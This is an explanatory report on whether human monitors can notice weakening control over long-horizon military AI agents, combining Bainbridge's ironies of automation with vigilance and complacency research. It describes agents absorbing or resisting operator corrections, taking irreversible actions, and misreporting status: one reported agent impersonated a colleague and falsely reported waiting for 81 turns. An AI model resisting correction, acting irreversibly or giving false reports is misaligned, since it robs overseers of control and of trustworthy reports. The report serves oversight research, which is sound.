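# Bainbridge's Ironies of Automation and Military AI Agents: Can Human Monitors Notice Control Degrading?

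## What is a military AI agent, and what would losing control of one look like?

A military AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal for an armed force over many steps, choosing its own plans and using software tools, without a person approving each step. US Army Cyber Command, which defends the Army's computer networks and attacks those of adversaries, has been building such agents since April 2026. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, described the work at a conference that October, and Lawrence (2026) reported the details in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*. A team called Task Force Lexington trained agents for jobs such as data engineer and exploitation analyst, ran them in a closed test environment, then put them to work inside the Army's part of the Defense Department network. Human operators check an agent's work and retrain it before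 starting the next task with it. The command plans to relax the limits on the agents gradually as they learn.

Those operators are monitors, people who watch a system and are expected to notice and respond when it goes wrong. Eubank said that none of the agents "have strayed to this point". That assurance depends on how well the agents were checked, because some faults are silent, meaning that they set off no alarm and are found only if somebody looks for them. The question is whether a monitor would notice human control weakening early enough to act. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave a pessimistic answer for an earlier generation of machines in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that automating a process leaves its operator with tasks that people do badly: watching for rare faults and taking over when one occurs.

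An agent is long-horizon when it runs for hours or days, through many dependent steps, between human decisions. How long an agent works between checks matters a great deal, because reviewing ten minutes of its activity is a different task from reviewing a day of it. Lawrence reports no figure for this interval.

### What separates an agent from a waypoint drone

A waypoint drone flies through a list of coordinates loaded before take-off, so an operator can check whether it is behaving as planned by comparing its track with the list. An agent has no such list to check against. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus scaffolding. The model is usually a large language model, and the scaffolding is the software around it that supplies tools, a memory and a planning loop. On each pass of the loop, the model takes in the goal and the stored record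 of events so far, picks a next step, calls a tool to carry it out, and revises the plan based on the result.

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, argues that this design can fail in ways that older military automation could not. A waypoint drone does not interpret instructions, so it cannot misread them, and a pre-programmed targeting system cannot take in a correction and then plan around it.

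A monitor can check a waypoint drone by comparing its track with a list of waypoints, and if the drone leaves its route, something has gone wrong. With an AI agent, the monitor has no fixed plan to compare against. An agent that drops its earlier plan may be doing exactly what its operators wanted, so the monitor has to judge whether the new plan still serves the order, which takes more knowledge and more time.

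### Agents in use and agents on paper

Much of the AI that US forces already use is on office computers. GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's general AI platform, reached 1.5 million users in six months, according to Nichols. Researchers at Fudan University cite a Pentagon statement that the platform has hundreds of thousands of agents. That figure doesn't show how many of them do anything riskier than paperwork.

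The news digest *Breaking Defense Highlights Agentic AI for Faster Military Mission Planning* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit supplies planning agents to US Pacific Command and US European Command through a programme called Thunderforge. The agents take hours to build simulation scenarios that used to take specialists weeks to code. The digest also cites independent testing in which planning teams finished mission analysis 36% faster, with output at least as good as that of control groups. That figure deserves caution because it is second-hand and comes from an item about an eBook by Scale AI, a company that builds the system. It also doesn't measure whether the planners caught the agents' mistakes.

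Vincent (2026) reported in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that technical experts working beside operators at US Transportation Command prototyped dozens of apps, including AI bots, during the Iran war. Using prototypes in a war makes it harder to distinguish testing from fielding.

Agent Network comes closer to the use of force, but the public evidence for it is an announcement. The Pentagon launched the project on 30 June 2026 with its Indo-Pacific, Southern and European commands. 林 (2026), in the Chinese-language news report *美國防部發布「代理人網絡」強化戰場情報分析*, describes a plan for agents to scan intelligence and operational systems and turn the results into courses of action for a commander. The Pentagon says the technology will not select or attack targets on its own, and promises testing and operational evaluation during the project. Tucker (2026),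 in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reported that the attraction is speed. A commander who receives options that quickly still makes the decision, but has little chance to retrace how the agents produced them.

Other programmes were still in development in autumn 2026. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents that Army Cyber Command circulated to potential contractors for an offensive programme codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE. Its agents would move through an adversary's computer systems by themselves and "neutralize" targets, which could mean disabling a threat or deleting it. Project Griffin, an Army effort to build defensive agents, had narrowed more than 100 industry submissions to two companies by October. The Pentagon was also still setting up a command for autonomous weapons more broadly. On 2 December,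 *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported new deadlines for the command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

### What the human is there to do

The agent can propose each action and wait for a person to approve it, which is usually called having a human in the loop. A person on the loop watches while the agent acts and can step in. A reviewer reads the record after the action has had its effect.

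One system can combine these roles. With a tool like Agent Network, a commander can approve every strike while nobody approves the searches and inferences that produced the options. In Eubank's account of Task Force Lexington, humans oversee the agents and check their work between tasks, which fits both watching and reviewing. It matters which of the two they mostly do, because a reviewer finds a fault after it has happened and can prevent only later ones.

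The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapon designs to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is less strict than requiring them to approve every action. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a think-tank commentary on the pre-2023 version, notes that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in department policy.

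The directive classifies weapons by the operator's role. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself, but an operator can halt it before it does unacceptable damage. Other autonomous weapons need no further human intervention once someone has activated them. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, matches these categories to the more familiar terms "in the loop" and "on the loop". Operator supervision works only if the operator notices trouble in time. The directive calls for interfaces that show the system's status and give clear procedures for switching functions off, but it doesn't specify how quickly or reliably an operator must detect a fault.

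The directive's scope clause excludes cyberspace capabilities and systems that are not weapons, according to AGORA's unofficial copy of the text, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. Task Force Lexington's agents therefore fall outside the directive, and on a plain reading, so does a planning tool like Thunderforge.

All of this describes the January 2023 text. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update it, within 90 days according to the Office of Senator Gallego (2026). On 24 July, Tan described the update as still pending. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) asked what would offset the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited operators' ability to exercise judgement. A Senate committee approved a draft that would put the "appropriate levels" formula into law, according to the Arms Control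 Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft does not specify what that judgement would look like, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also notes this gap.

### Control, and its degradation

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that people who write about losing control of AI seldom establish what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, whose achievement is not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. On their account this has four requirements:

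- The person or group in control can set goals and change them.
- A working loop connects sensing, decision-making and intervention.
- The system has enough capacity to cope with whatever disturbs it, a property that cyberneticists call requisite variety.
- The goals of the system's parts agree well enough with the goals of the whole.

A monitor belongs to the sensing part of that loop. Sensing can fail even when the sensors are still running, and Chin and colleagues mention distortion, bias, too coarse a picture, and indicators that lag behind events. A commander whose sensing has failed in one of these ways still has full formal power to give orders and call a halt, but sees no reason to use it.

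Chin and colleagues also argue that a commander can lose control at one level and keep it at another, so control is not simply present or absent. If a surveillance drone does not follow its orders, the river crossing can still succeed if other sensors cover it. The mission can also fail even though the drone did everything it was ordered to do.

Control degradation is a narrower notion, meaning a gradual decline in how much human instructions and corrections determine what a system does, before humans lose control outright. Chin and colleagues care mostly about whether people get what they want, but the narrower notion suits monitors better because they can compare an order with what the agent then does, hours before anyone knows whether the mission worked.

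### Six ways control could weaken

Sahoo derives six failures from the capabilities that distinguish agents from older automation. Most of the examples below are illustrations, and none comes from a recorded military incident.

Interpretive divergence occurs when an agent interprets an order differently from how the operator meant it. For example, a commander tells an agent to "clear" a road, meaning that its drones should check for mines, but the agent plans to remove the vehicles. Ordinary ambiguity can cause this, but an adversary can also mislead the agent into misinterpreting an authentic order by planting false intelligence or spoofing a sensor.

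Correction absorption results from replanning. The agent acknowledges a correction but fits it into its existing strategy and behaves much as before. In a hypothetical scenario from Sahoo, a commander tells a group of surveillance drones to disregard a false target. One drone confirms the instruction but moves only 40% of its sensor time away from the area.

In belief resistance, the agent gives the evidence it has accumulated more weight than the operator's authority. For example, an AI agent analyzing intelligence has judged it very likely that a truck is a missile launcher. An officer with a better source rejects the assessment, but the agent keeps the truck at the top of its list. Belief resistance can contribute to correction absorption. In Sahoo's scenario, the drone with the most false evidence is also the one that barely changes course.

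Commitment irreversibility arises from the agent's tools. For example, a network-defence agent might disable some accounts, change some keys and delete some files. Each step is minor and permitted, but together they leave the unit unable to restore a link it needs.

State divergence is a growing gap between what the agent is doing and what the operator thinks it is doing. For example, after six hours an operator orders an agent to stop scanning "that server", but the agent has long since moved to another part of the network, where the order makes no sense. Sahoo concedes that older automation had a partial version of this problem, so past research on operators applies more directly to it than to the other failures.

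Cascade severance requires several agents. One drone with corrupted data behaves oddly, and its neighbours respond defensively and become harder to correct. Their behaviour then looks odd to the rest of the group, which reacts the same way. Each response is reasonable on its own, but the commander loses control of the formation.

Sahoo proposes a measurement for each failure and combines the measurements into a Control Quality Score, a real-time number from 0 to 1. Without such a tool, a human monitor would have to rely on traces like these.

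| Failure | Trace a monitor could find | What looks normal meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | The agent's stated plan does not match the commander's intent | The order is genuine and the agent reports compliance |
| Correction absorption | Behaviour is almost the same before and after a correction | The acknowledgement arrives promptly |
| Belief resistance | The agent's confidence stays high after the operator rejects its assessment | The agent cites evidence, and may be right |
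| Commitment irreversibility | A rising total of actions that nobody can undo | Every action is small and within permissions |
| State divergence | The agent's status summary contradicts the operator's own account of the mission | Routine messages keep flowing |
| Cascade severance | Several agents flag one another or stop responding in quick succession | Each agent's reaction makes sense by itself |

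Only cascade severance produces anything like an alarm. To notice commitment irreversibility, someone has to keep a running count. The other four show up only when the monitor compares what they see now with what they remember, either what the order meant or what the agent was doing before the correction. The signs also overlap. An order that changes nothing could be caused by correction absorption or state divergence, and a monitor who guesses wrong may repeat the order when it would be better to find out what the agent is now doing.

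### What long runs have shown

Sahoo presents an argument and a scenario but no experiments. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied real agents in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examining 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems on civilian tasks, mostly research questions. They had Anthropic's model Claude read the full record of each run and identify the earliest error that led to the failure, the point where the failure became visible, and any evidence in between that contradicted the error.

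Errors entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the visible symptom followed after a median gap of 67% of the run. In a ten-hour mission with those proportions, the error would enter during the second hour and become visible more than six hours later. In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure. No agent acted on that evidence in 88% of those cases, or roughly six in ten of all failed runs.

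Wang and colleagues retell a case from a simulated software company that shows how this would look to a monitor. An agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. It then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply, so anyone reading its status messages would have thought the colleague was slow to answer.

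Some failures were even harder to notice. In 26 of 58 runs from one part of the data, a content filter shut down the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced, so the job looked finished from the outside. This finding is firmer than the others because it comes from a plain text search of the records rather than Claude's judgement.

The study is a limited guide to military agents. Claude rated its confidence as high for only 38 of the records. Wang and colleagues looked only at failures, so the figures cannot measure how often agents fail, or how often successful runs also contain ignored evidence. Most runs were short, with a median of 33 steps in one group and 9 in another, and the recorded systems predate the strongest models of late 2026.

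This is also not a test of goal drift, in which an agent gradually comes to pursue something other than its assigned goal. An early mistake that persists is not a gradual change, so a monitor who waits for behaviour to change may see none. Wang and colleagues cite a longer-running benchmark, a simulated vending business whose runs exceed 20 million tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). Every model tested had some runs that derailed through misread delivery schedules, forgotten orders or repeated loops. These failures show that agents can go off task over long periods, but the benchmark does not distinguish a change of goal from other causes.

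These records give some support to two of Sahoo's six failures. The waiting agent comes close to state divergence, since its reports would have given an operator a false picture of the task. The renamed account is a small example of commitment irreversibility, because resetting the agent's memory would not have changed the name back. The other four remain hypotheses on this evidence, since Wang and colleagues did not test how agents respond when a human corrects them mid-run. Their closest evidence is that an agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the failed runs, and the response did not remove the error in any of them.

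## What did Bainbridge argue about people left to watch a machine?

If an agent does not act on evidence of its own mistakes, somebody else has to notice them, and the usual plan is to have a person watch it. Bainbridge examined that plan in process industries such as refineries and power stations, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Her five-page 1983 paper draws on other people's research and includes no new experiment. She used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to what one would expect. Engineers automate partly to remove the unreliable human, yet she argued that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human operator may be.

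Bainbridge argued that designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can, but that designers also make mistakes, which can be a major source of trouble in the finished plant. The operator keeps the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection with little support. The operator's two remaining jobs are to monitor whether the automatic system is working correctly and, if it isn't, to call somebody more experienced or take over.

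### Why watching is hard

Bainbridge based her best-known claim on studies of vigilance (the ability to keep detecting rare signals) published by the psychologist Mackworth in 1950. She wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. She concluded that watching for unlikely abnormalities is "humanly impossible" and that an alarm with a sound signal has to do it instead. This conclusion goes further than the evidence she cited, because a person whose attention has declined may still catch some faults. Wiener and Curry were more cautious in *Flight-Deck Automation* (1980), a NASA report that she drew on. They pointed out that vigilance research dealt mostly with simple perception, such as detecting a light, and listed as an open question whether performance also declines when monitoring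 requires calculation and memory.

Somebody has to notice when an alarm itself has stopped working. Operators may miss this because people do not watch equipment closely once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making operators keep a log is a classic way to force them to pay attention, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms can still be useful. Wiener and Curry reported a dramatic fall in crashes into terrain after Congress mandated the ground proximity warning system in 1974, even though pilots often complained about its false alarms.

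Bainbridge considered it a more serious problem that a company installs a computer because it controls the process better than the operator, then asks the operator to check it. In a batch process, where variables such as temperature have to follow a set path over time, the operator needs special training or a special display to know the right value at each moment. If designers can fully specify the decisions, a computer can make them faster than a person, using more factors and more exact criteria. Nobody can then check in real time that the computer is following its rules, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make those decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to accept or reject them.

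This is an argument from logic, and it proves less than it seems to, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. A clerk who could not have planned a delivery round can still see that the van is heading for the wrong town. The argument is more convincing as a reason to expect that the errors that get through will be those that look acceptable. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, raise the same problem of speed for AI agents, whose intermediate steps arrive faster than users can meaningfully review them.

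Automatic control can also "camouflage" a fault by correcting for it. If a tank develops a slow leak, the controller opens the inlet valve further, so the level on the display stays at its target. The level falls only once the valve is fully open and there is no spare flow left to correct it.

Strauch's 2017 review *Ironies of Automation*, which borrows Bainbridge's title, describes a case of this in a Boeing 747SP that lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet. The autopilot held the course by steering harder and harder against the uneven thrust. When it reached its limit, it sounded an alert and disengaged, and the aircraft went into a spiral dive. The aircraft was within seconds of hitting the sea when the pilots regained control. Investigators faulted the captain for not monitoring the flight instruments properly, which suggests that someone watching them could have seen the problem.

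Van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025) tested this idea directly in *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*. They gave 20 pilots in a simulator two faults that developed gradually, each once with the autopilot on and once while flying by hand. In the icing scenario, the nose tended to rise and the autopilot countered this by moving the control column forward. With the autopilot on, eight pilots noticed the problem only when the aircraft began to stall, compared with two when flying by hand. On average, however, pilots noticed only about eight seconds later with the autopilot on, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance. In the other scenario, an engine slowly lost power, and pilots noticed after about 20 seconds whether or not the autopilot was on. With it on, most of them saw the problem on an engine gauge.

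Camouflage therefore seems to matter most when a fault shows up only in what the automation is correcting. Pilots who kept their hands on the column while the autopilot flew noticed the ice 23 seconds earlier on average than those who did not, presumably because they could feel the autopilot's corrections. The two late detections in manual flight complicate Bainbridge's account, because those pilots had apparently corrected for the ice without realising it. A human controller can therefore hide a fault too. Each scenario lasted 8 to 12 minutes, so the experiment does not test long watches.

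### Why taking over is hard, and how that affects noticing

An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a novice makes the output swing above and below the target. Physical skills fade without use, especially the fine judgement of when and how far to move a control. A former expert who has spent a long time monitoring may therefore take over as a novice, and struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction. The takeover comes just when the process is likely to need unusual actions.

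Strauch found a close match in a cruise ship accident. The captain and staff captain had entered the wrong sea state into the automatic navigation system, and the ship began to wander. They raised the steering limit to silence the alarms, which made the problem worse, then handed over to the second mate and left the bridge. The second mate, who did not know about the settings, took manual control and steered the ship into wider and wider swings. It heeled by 24 degrees, injuring 298 people.

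To diagnose a fault, an operator needs to know how the process behaves. People retrieve such knowledge less efficiently when they seldom use it, and Bainbridge argued that they develop it only through use and feedback, so classroom teaching is not enough. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on operators who had once controlled them by hand, and that later operators would not have that experience. If she was right, an automated plant could look safe for years while depending on skills that new operators were not developing.

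The operator also needs what Bainbridge called working storage, a running picture of the current state of the process. It consists more of predictions and decisions than of raw readings. An operator might remember, for example, that a tank will need attention in ten minutes. This picture takes time to build, so manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to form it. A monitor who suddenly has to act can use only minimal information until they have had time to check and think.

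These problems affect whether monitors notice a fault as well as how they respond to it. A monitor who does not know how the process should behave has nothing to compare the display with. One who has not kept track of the process may not see that a normal-looking reading is strange given what happened an hour earlier. Calling a supervisor may not help, because the supervisor may be just as out of practice.

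A pipeline rupture near Marshall, Michigan, in 2010 shows how these problems can combine. According to Strauch, alarms sounded in the control centre almost at once. The operators noticed them but blamed a harmless break in the flow caused by changes in height along the pipeline, and the supervisors they called in agreed. They kept to that explanation for more than 17 hours and twice ran the pumps, which pushed more oil into a river.

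Bainbridge also thought the work could wear people down, since it is boring and carries heavy responsibility but gives them no chance to maintain the skills it requires. She knew of one automated plant where the operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless management was there.

### Her remedies and their limits

Bainbridge described a paradox in which automation gives the operator a task that only somebody actively controlling the process can do. For rare events that need to be noticed quickly, she recommended artificial help, "if necessary even alarms on alarms", preferably with some analysis of what the alarms mean. She warned that too many flashing red lights would confuse people. Displays could show the correct values for the process, but operators will not watch a display if the computer hardly ever fails. A computer that can generate the correct values could also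 check the process itself, which again raises the question of who checks the computer.

She also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". Engineers often praise graceful degradation, in which performance declines gradually, but this gives a human monitor no clear moment when something has gone wrong. Wiener and Curry had described a Boeing 707 whose autopilot disengaged so gently over the Atlantic that the aircraft lost 30,000 feet before the crew recovered. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) reviews an older simulator study that also fits Bainbridge's advice. Pilots missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot went dead, but only 5 of 216 in which it drifted off slowly. But designers can make a failure obvious only if they have some idea of what it will look like.

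Bainbridge argued that if a person has to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and criteria, and work at a speed, that the person can follow. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with a decision cannot trace it back to find where the disagreement begins. A method that the person can follow may be less efficient, which would give up some of the benefit of automating.

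Bainbridge rejected the idea of making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which computer help made performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer only added to their work.

To preserve skill, Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for emergencies has to teach general strategies. Written procedures don't cover everything either, and she found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence to fill the gaps. The most successful systems rarely need anyone to intervene, so they may require the most spending on training.

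Bainbridge's advice on takeover depended on how much time a failure leaves to respond. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. If the process can safely run on for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and shut it down. A failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. She wrote that nobody should build the process if engineers cannot provide that response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. An aircraft cannot be shut down in flight, so a person or an automatic system has to stabilise it.

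### How much of this rested on data

Bainbridge cited published research on the limits of attention and on the difference between novice and expert control. Her other evidence was thinner, since the study of unhelpful computer aid was a conference talk and the night-shift story was an anecdote. Her arguments about who watches the alarm and about the impossibility of checking a better decision-maker rested on reasoning. She offered no experiment on camouflage, and described the worry about the next generation only as "some concern". She also cited no study that followed the whole sequence from a long watch to a missed fault and a failed takeover.

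The evidence for her central paradox was also disputed. Gawron's review describes research comparing people who monitor a system with people who control it as sparse and contradictory. In experiments by Kessel and Wickens, people tracking a moving target detected failures faster and more accurately when they controlled the system by hand. Ephrath and Curry found the opposite in a landing simulator, where 15 professional pilots missed failures only on an axis they were flying manually.

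Gawron favours an explanation from the engineer William Rouse, whom Bainbridge also cites. In Rouse's account, controlling a system helps people detect failures if it gives them direct clues and leaves them enough attention to use those clues, but otherwise only adds to their work. The paradox is therefore too sweeping, since a busy controller may notice less than a monitor with time to look around.

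### What later reviewers made of it

Strauch doubts that anyone will resolve the ironies soon. Designers cannot promise a system free of unforeseen faults, so regulators and the public will keep demanding a human to deal with them. He also blames economics, because designers keep adding functions while training costs money and brings in no revenue. In 2013 a Boeing 777 crashed at San Francisco after its pilots failed to notice that their airspeed was falling. Their airline had discouraged even occasional manual flying. Crews in 1984 and 2009 had also failed to monitor airspeed that they had left to the automation.

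Strauch's cases show that the failures Bainbridge described do happen, but not how often. He selected accidents, so his cases leave out the occasions when a monitor caught a fault in time. He also reports that airline accidents have become rarer. The United States commonly had two or three major airline accidents a year around 1983, but when he wrote, its most recent fatal jet accident was in 2013. He attributes the improvement to better procedures, oversight, training and equipment, including systems that warn pilots about terrain and other aircraft. Automation can evidently make an industry much safer even if its monitors are still poor at catching the remaining faults.

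Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, object to treating people as unreliable machine parts. They call human variability "an indispensable asset", because designs and procedures never quite fit the work and people adapt to compensate. In one of their examples, operating theatre staff with new equipment for monitoring heart-surgery patients developed an elaborate set-up routine that the designers had not planned. They used it before each operation to help them follow rapid changes in blood pressure.

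Hollnagel and Dekker add that Bainbridge did not explicitly address the assumption that a machine can replace a person at one task without changing the rest of the work, but she came close when she wrote that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. Hollnagel and Dekker's defence of variability applies more to coping with a problem than to spotting it, since people usually have to notice a problem before they can adapt to it. But the operating-theatre example suggests that monitors who can rearrange their own tools may notice more than Bainbridge expected.

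### Conditions and predictions

Bainbridge was writing about work in which faults are rare and the operator has little to do between them. The process has measurable variables, and somebody knows what values they should take. Designers can fully specify the rules the computer follows, and it usually follows them better than a person would. The operator is responsible for abnormal conditions and has some way to take control. She expected operators to lose less skill where alarms are frequent, because they would get practice as part of their normal work.

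Under those conditions, her argument implies eight predictions about detection, each of which an experiment could contradict:

1. People watching a display on which little happens detect fewer faults after about half an hour than they did at the start.
2. The longer a system has worked acceptably, the less closely people check it and the more of its failures they miss.
3. Routine tasks meant to hold attention, such as keeping a log, do not restore detection.
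4. Alarms improve detection of the faults they cover, but people often fail to notice when an alarm has stopped working.
5. When a system decides faster, or on more factors, than its monitor can follow, the monitor misses wrong decisions that look acceptable.
6. People notice a fault later when automation compensates for it than when the same fault shows openly.
7. People who have only been watching a process notice and identify faults more slowly than people who have been controlling it, and do better if they first have time to build a picture of its state.
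8. Monitors who have lost their practical skill, or never acquired it, recognise fewer faults than those who still practise.

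## How often do people miss failures in a system that usually works?

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, but the longer they watched, the more submarines they missed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, and his experiments are the source of Bainbridge's half-hour limit.

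Shalev describes the main experiment in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. Participants watched a pointer move around a blank white face, one step each second. Twelve times in every 20 minutes it skipped a step, and they had to report the skip. They missed many more skips after the first half hour, and their accuracy did not recover during the rest of a two-hour session. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Research Council chapter written with tank crews in mind, reports that accuracy falls by about 10% in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that.

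Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, reproduce results from three laboratories where signals came about 30 times an hour. In one laboratory, detection fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to slightly above 50%, over 80 minutes in one and two hours in the other. People therefore missed about 15% to 30% of signals even at the start. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that the decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes and that at least half of it comes in the first 15, so even the first half hour is not a safe period.

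### Missing a signal, or not reporting it

Suppose an operator watching a network-defence agent's log doesn't report an odd entry. The operator may have been unable to tell it from a normal entry, which psychologists call low sensitivity. They may have noticed it but decided it wasn't odd enough to report, which is a strict criterion. Or they may have been looking away or thinking about something else, which is a lapse. Better displays might help with low sensitivity, but they will do little for an operator who notices a problem and decides not to report it.

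Researchers try to separate sensitivity from criterion by counting false alarms as well as correct detections. If both fall, people have become more reluctant to report signals (a change in criterion). If only correct detections fall, people seem to have become worse at telling signals from background (a loss of sensitivity). The largest meta-analysis that Klein and Feltmate discuss, by See and colleagues in 1995, covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. Sensitivity fell during the watch in the vast majority of conditions, with a fairly large average effect size of 0.73.

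Thomson and colleagues challenged this kind of result in 2016. In many vigilance experiments, people raise almost no false alarms to begin with, so the number can hardly fall. If they grow more reluctant to report a signal, the change shows up only as fewer correct detections, which looks like lost sensitivity. In 2021, McCarley and Yamani used a method that also allowed for lapses, and found evidence of growing reluctance, lost sensitivity and lapses. But when another team applied the same method to a larger set of data, lapses explained the apparent loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate think it would be wrong to dismiss lost sensitivity altogether, and want researchers to repeat the older comparisons with better measures.

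Some of this reluctance may be sensible. The psychologist Angus Craig analysed 30 published studies and argued that people start a watch expecting more signals than there are, then adjust their reports to match the true rate. By the same logic, someone watching an agent that fails once a month will come to want strong evidence before raising an alarm.

### Boredom or exhausted attention

Psychologists also disagree about the cause. Robertson and colleagues proposed in 1997 that repetitive work makes people "mindless", and they gradually withdraw their attention because the task does little to hold it. Others think that watching is hard work that uses up a limited supply of attention faster than it can recover.

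Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003), in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, tested the boredom account by asking people how much workload and stress they felt in two types of vigilance task. They favored exhausted attention as the explanation. Other studies also suggest that watching is demanding. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people generally rate the workload of vigilance tasks higher than that of mental arithmetic. In one experiment, participants reported 120% more fatigue after 40 minutes.

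These ratings don't rule out boredom, because forcing oneself to attend to something dull can be tiring. One of Mackworth's results is also hard to explain by exhaustion. Some of his participants watched the clock while waiting for a telephone message, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Their detection rose sharply, even though they had not rested. *Mind wandering is associated with worsening attentional vigilance* (2024) adds some support for the idea that attention drifts. Klein and Feltmate expect several causes to operate at once, to different degrees in different tasks.

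If detection declines over time because monitors are bored, some extra work should help by breaking the monotony, but if they are exhausted, it should make detection worse. The experiments in *Vigilance and Target Detection* partly support both explanations. Adams and colleagues had people watch between 6 and 36 sources of information for several hours and found little or no decline, although people still missed many signals. Jerison asked people to watch three displays at once, and their detection declined from the first signal. Loeb and colleagues found that extra mental demand helps only up to a fairly low level, after which the decline returns. This suggests that a monitor might be able to do a little more than watch, but perhaps not watch one agent while briefing another and answering messages.

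### Does it happen outside the laboratory?

The wartime radar operators suggest that it does, but good evidence is harder to find from real jobs than from laboratories. Klein and Feltmate acknowledge that many experiments have become unrealistic. For example, to measure sensitivity, researchers have designed tasks that produce more false alarms than most real monitoring jobs would.

A study of US soldiers on simulated sentry duty came closer to real work. The soldiers stood in a foxhole position for three hours, watched a realistic scene for enemy silhouettes, and fired a rifle simulator at any they saw. They became slower to detect targets, and the researchers suggested limiting sentry duty to an hour or less. Lack of sleep can also make people miss more targets. In a simulated radar task, detection fell from 100% after 6 hours awake to 70% after 66 hours.

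The decrement can also be small or absent, depending on the signal. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that it does not occur when signals stay visible until somebody responds. *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables* (Bergum and Lehr, 1963) compared a light that sometimes failed to flash with a meter whose needle swung clearly away from zero. Army trainees detected 82% of signals on the light and 95% on the meter, and their performance on the meter hardly declined.

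An agent that stops with an error message is like the meter, and a tired monitor will probably notice it eventually. Correction absorption is harder to notice. Unlike a skipped step, it leaves evidence in the record, but a monitor can find it only through a before-and-after comparison.

### When a machine does most of the watching

Unlike Mackworth's participants, people who supervise automation can rely on its past success, which may lead them to check it less than its actual risk of failure warrants. Researchers call this automation complacency.

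Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested this with 24 adults on a simple flight simulator. Participants kept a moving target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic system watched four gauges. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a gauge needle shifted away from its normal position. Usually the system lit a red warning light and corrected the problem within four seconds. When it failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the needle and press a key.

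For half the participants, the system caught the same number of malfunctions in every ten-minute block, either 14 or 9 out of 16, leaving 2 or 7 for the human. For the other half, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. People with the alternating system soon caught more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while people with a constant system caught a much smaller share throughout the four half-hour sessions.

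Parasuraman and colleagues then switched off the automatic detection for the last 20 minutes and did nothing else to restore the participants' full attention. The participants now had to detect every malfunction themselves. Those who had used a constant system improved, but still did worse than those who had used an alternating one.

It made no significant difference whether the constant system caught 56% or 88% of malfunctions. This is surprising, because a more reliable machine should presumably make people more complacent, and it counts against the idea that people trust a system in proportion to its success. The system's consistency seemed to matter instead. But even the better version was far less reliable than most real automation. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could also limit performance at 99% reliability or more, but they didn't test this.

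Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, repeated the comparison in a larger study with 40 people. After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than those whose automation had alternating reliability. People detected failures very efficiently under both patterns when watching the gauges was their only task, but missed them when flying and fuel management competed for their attention.

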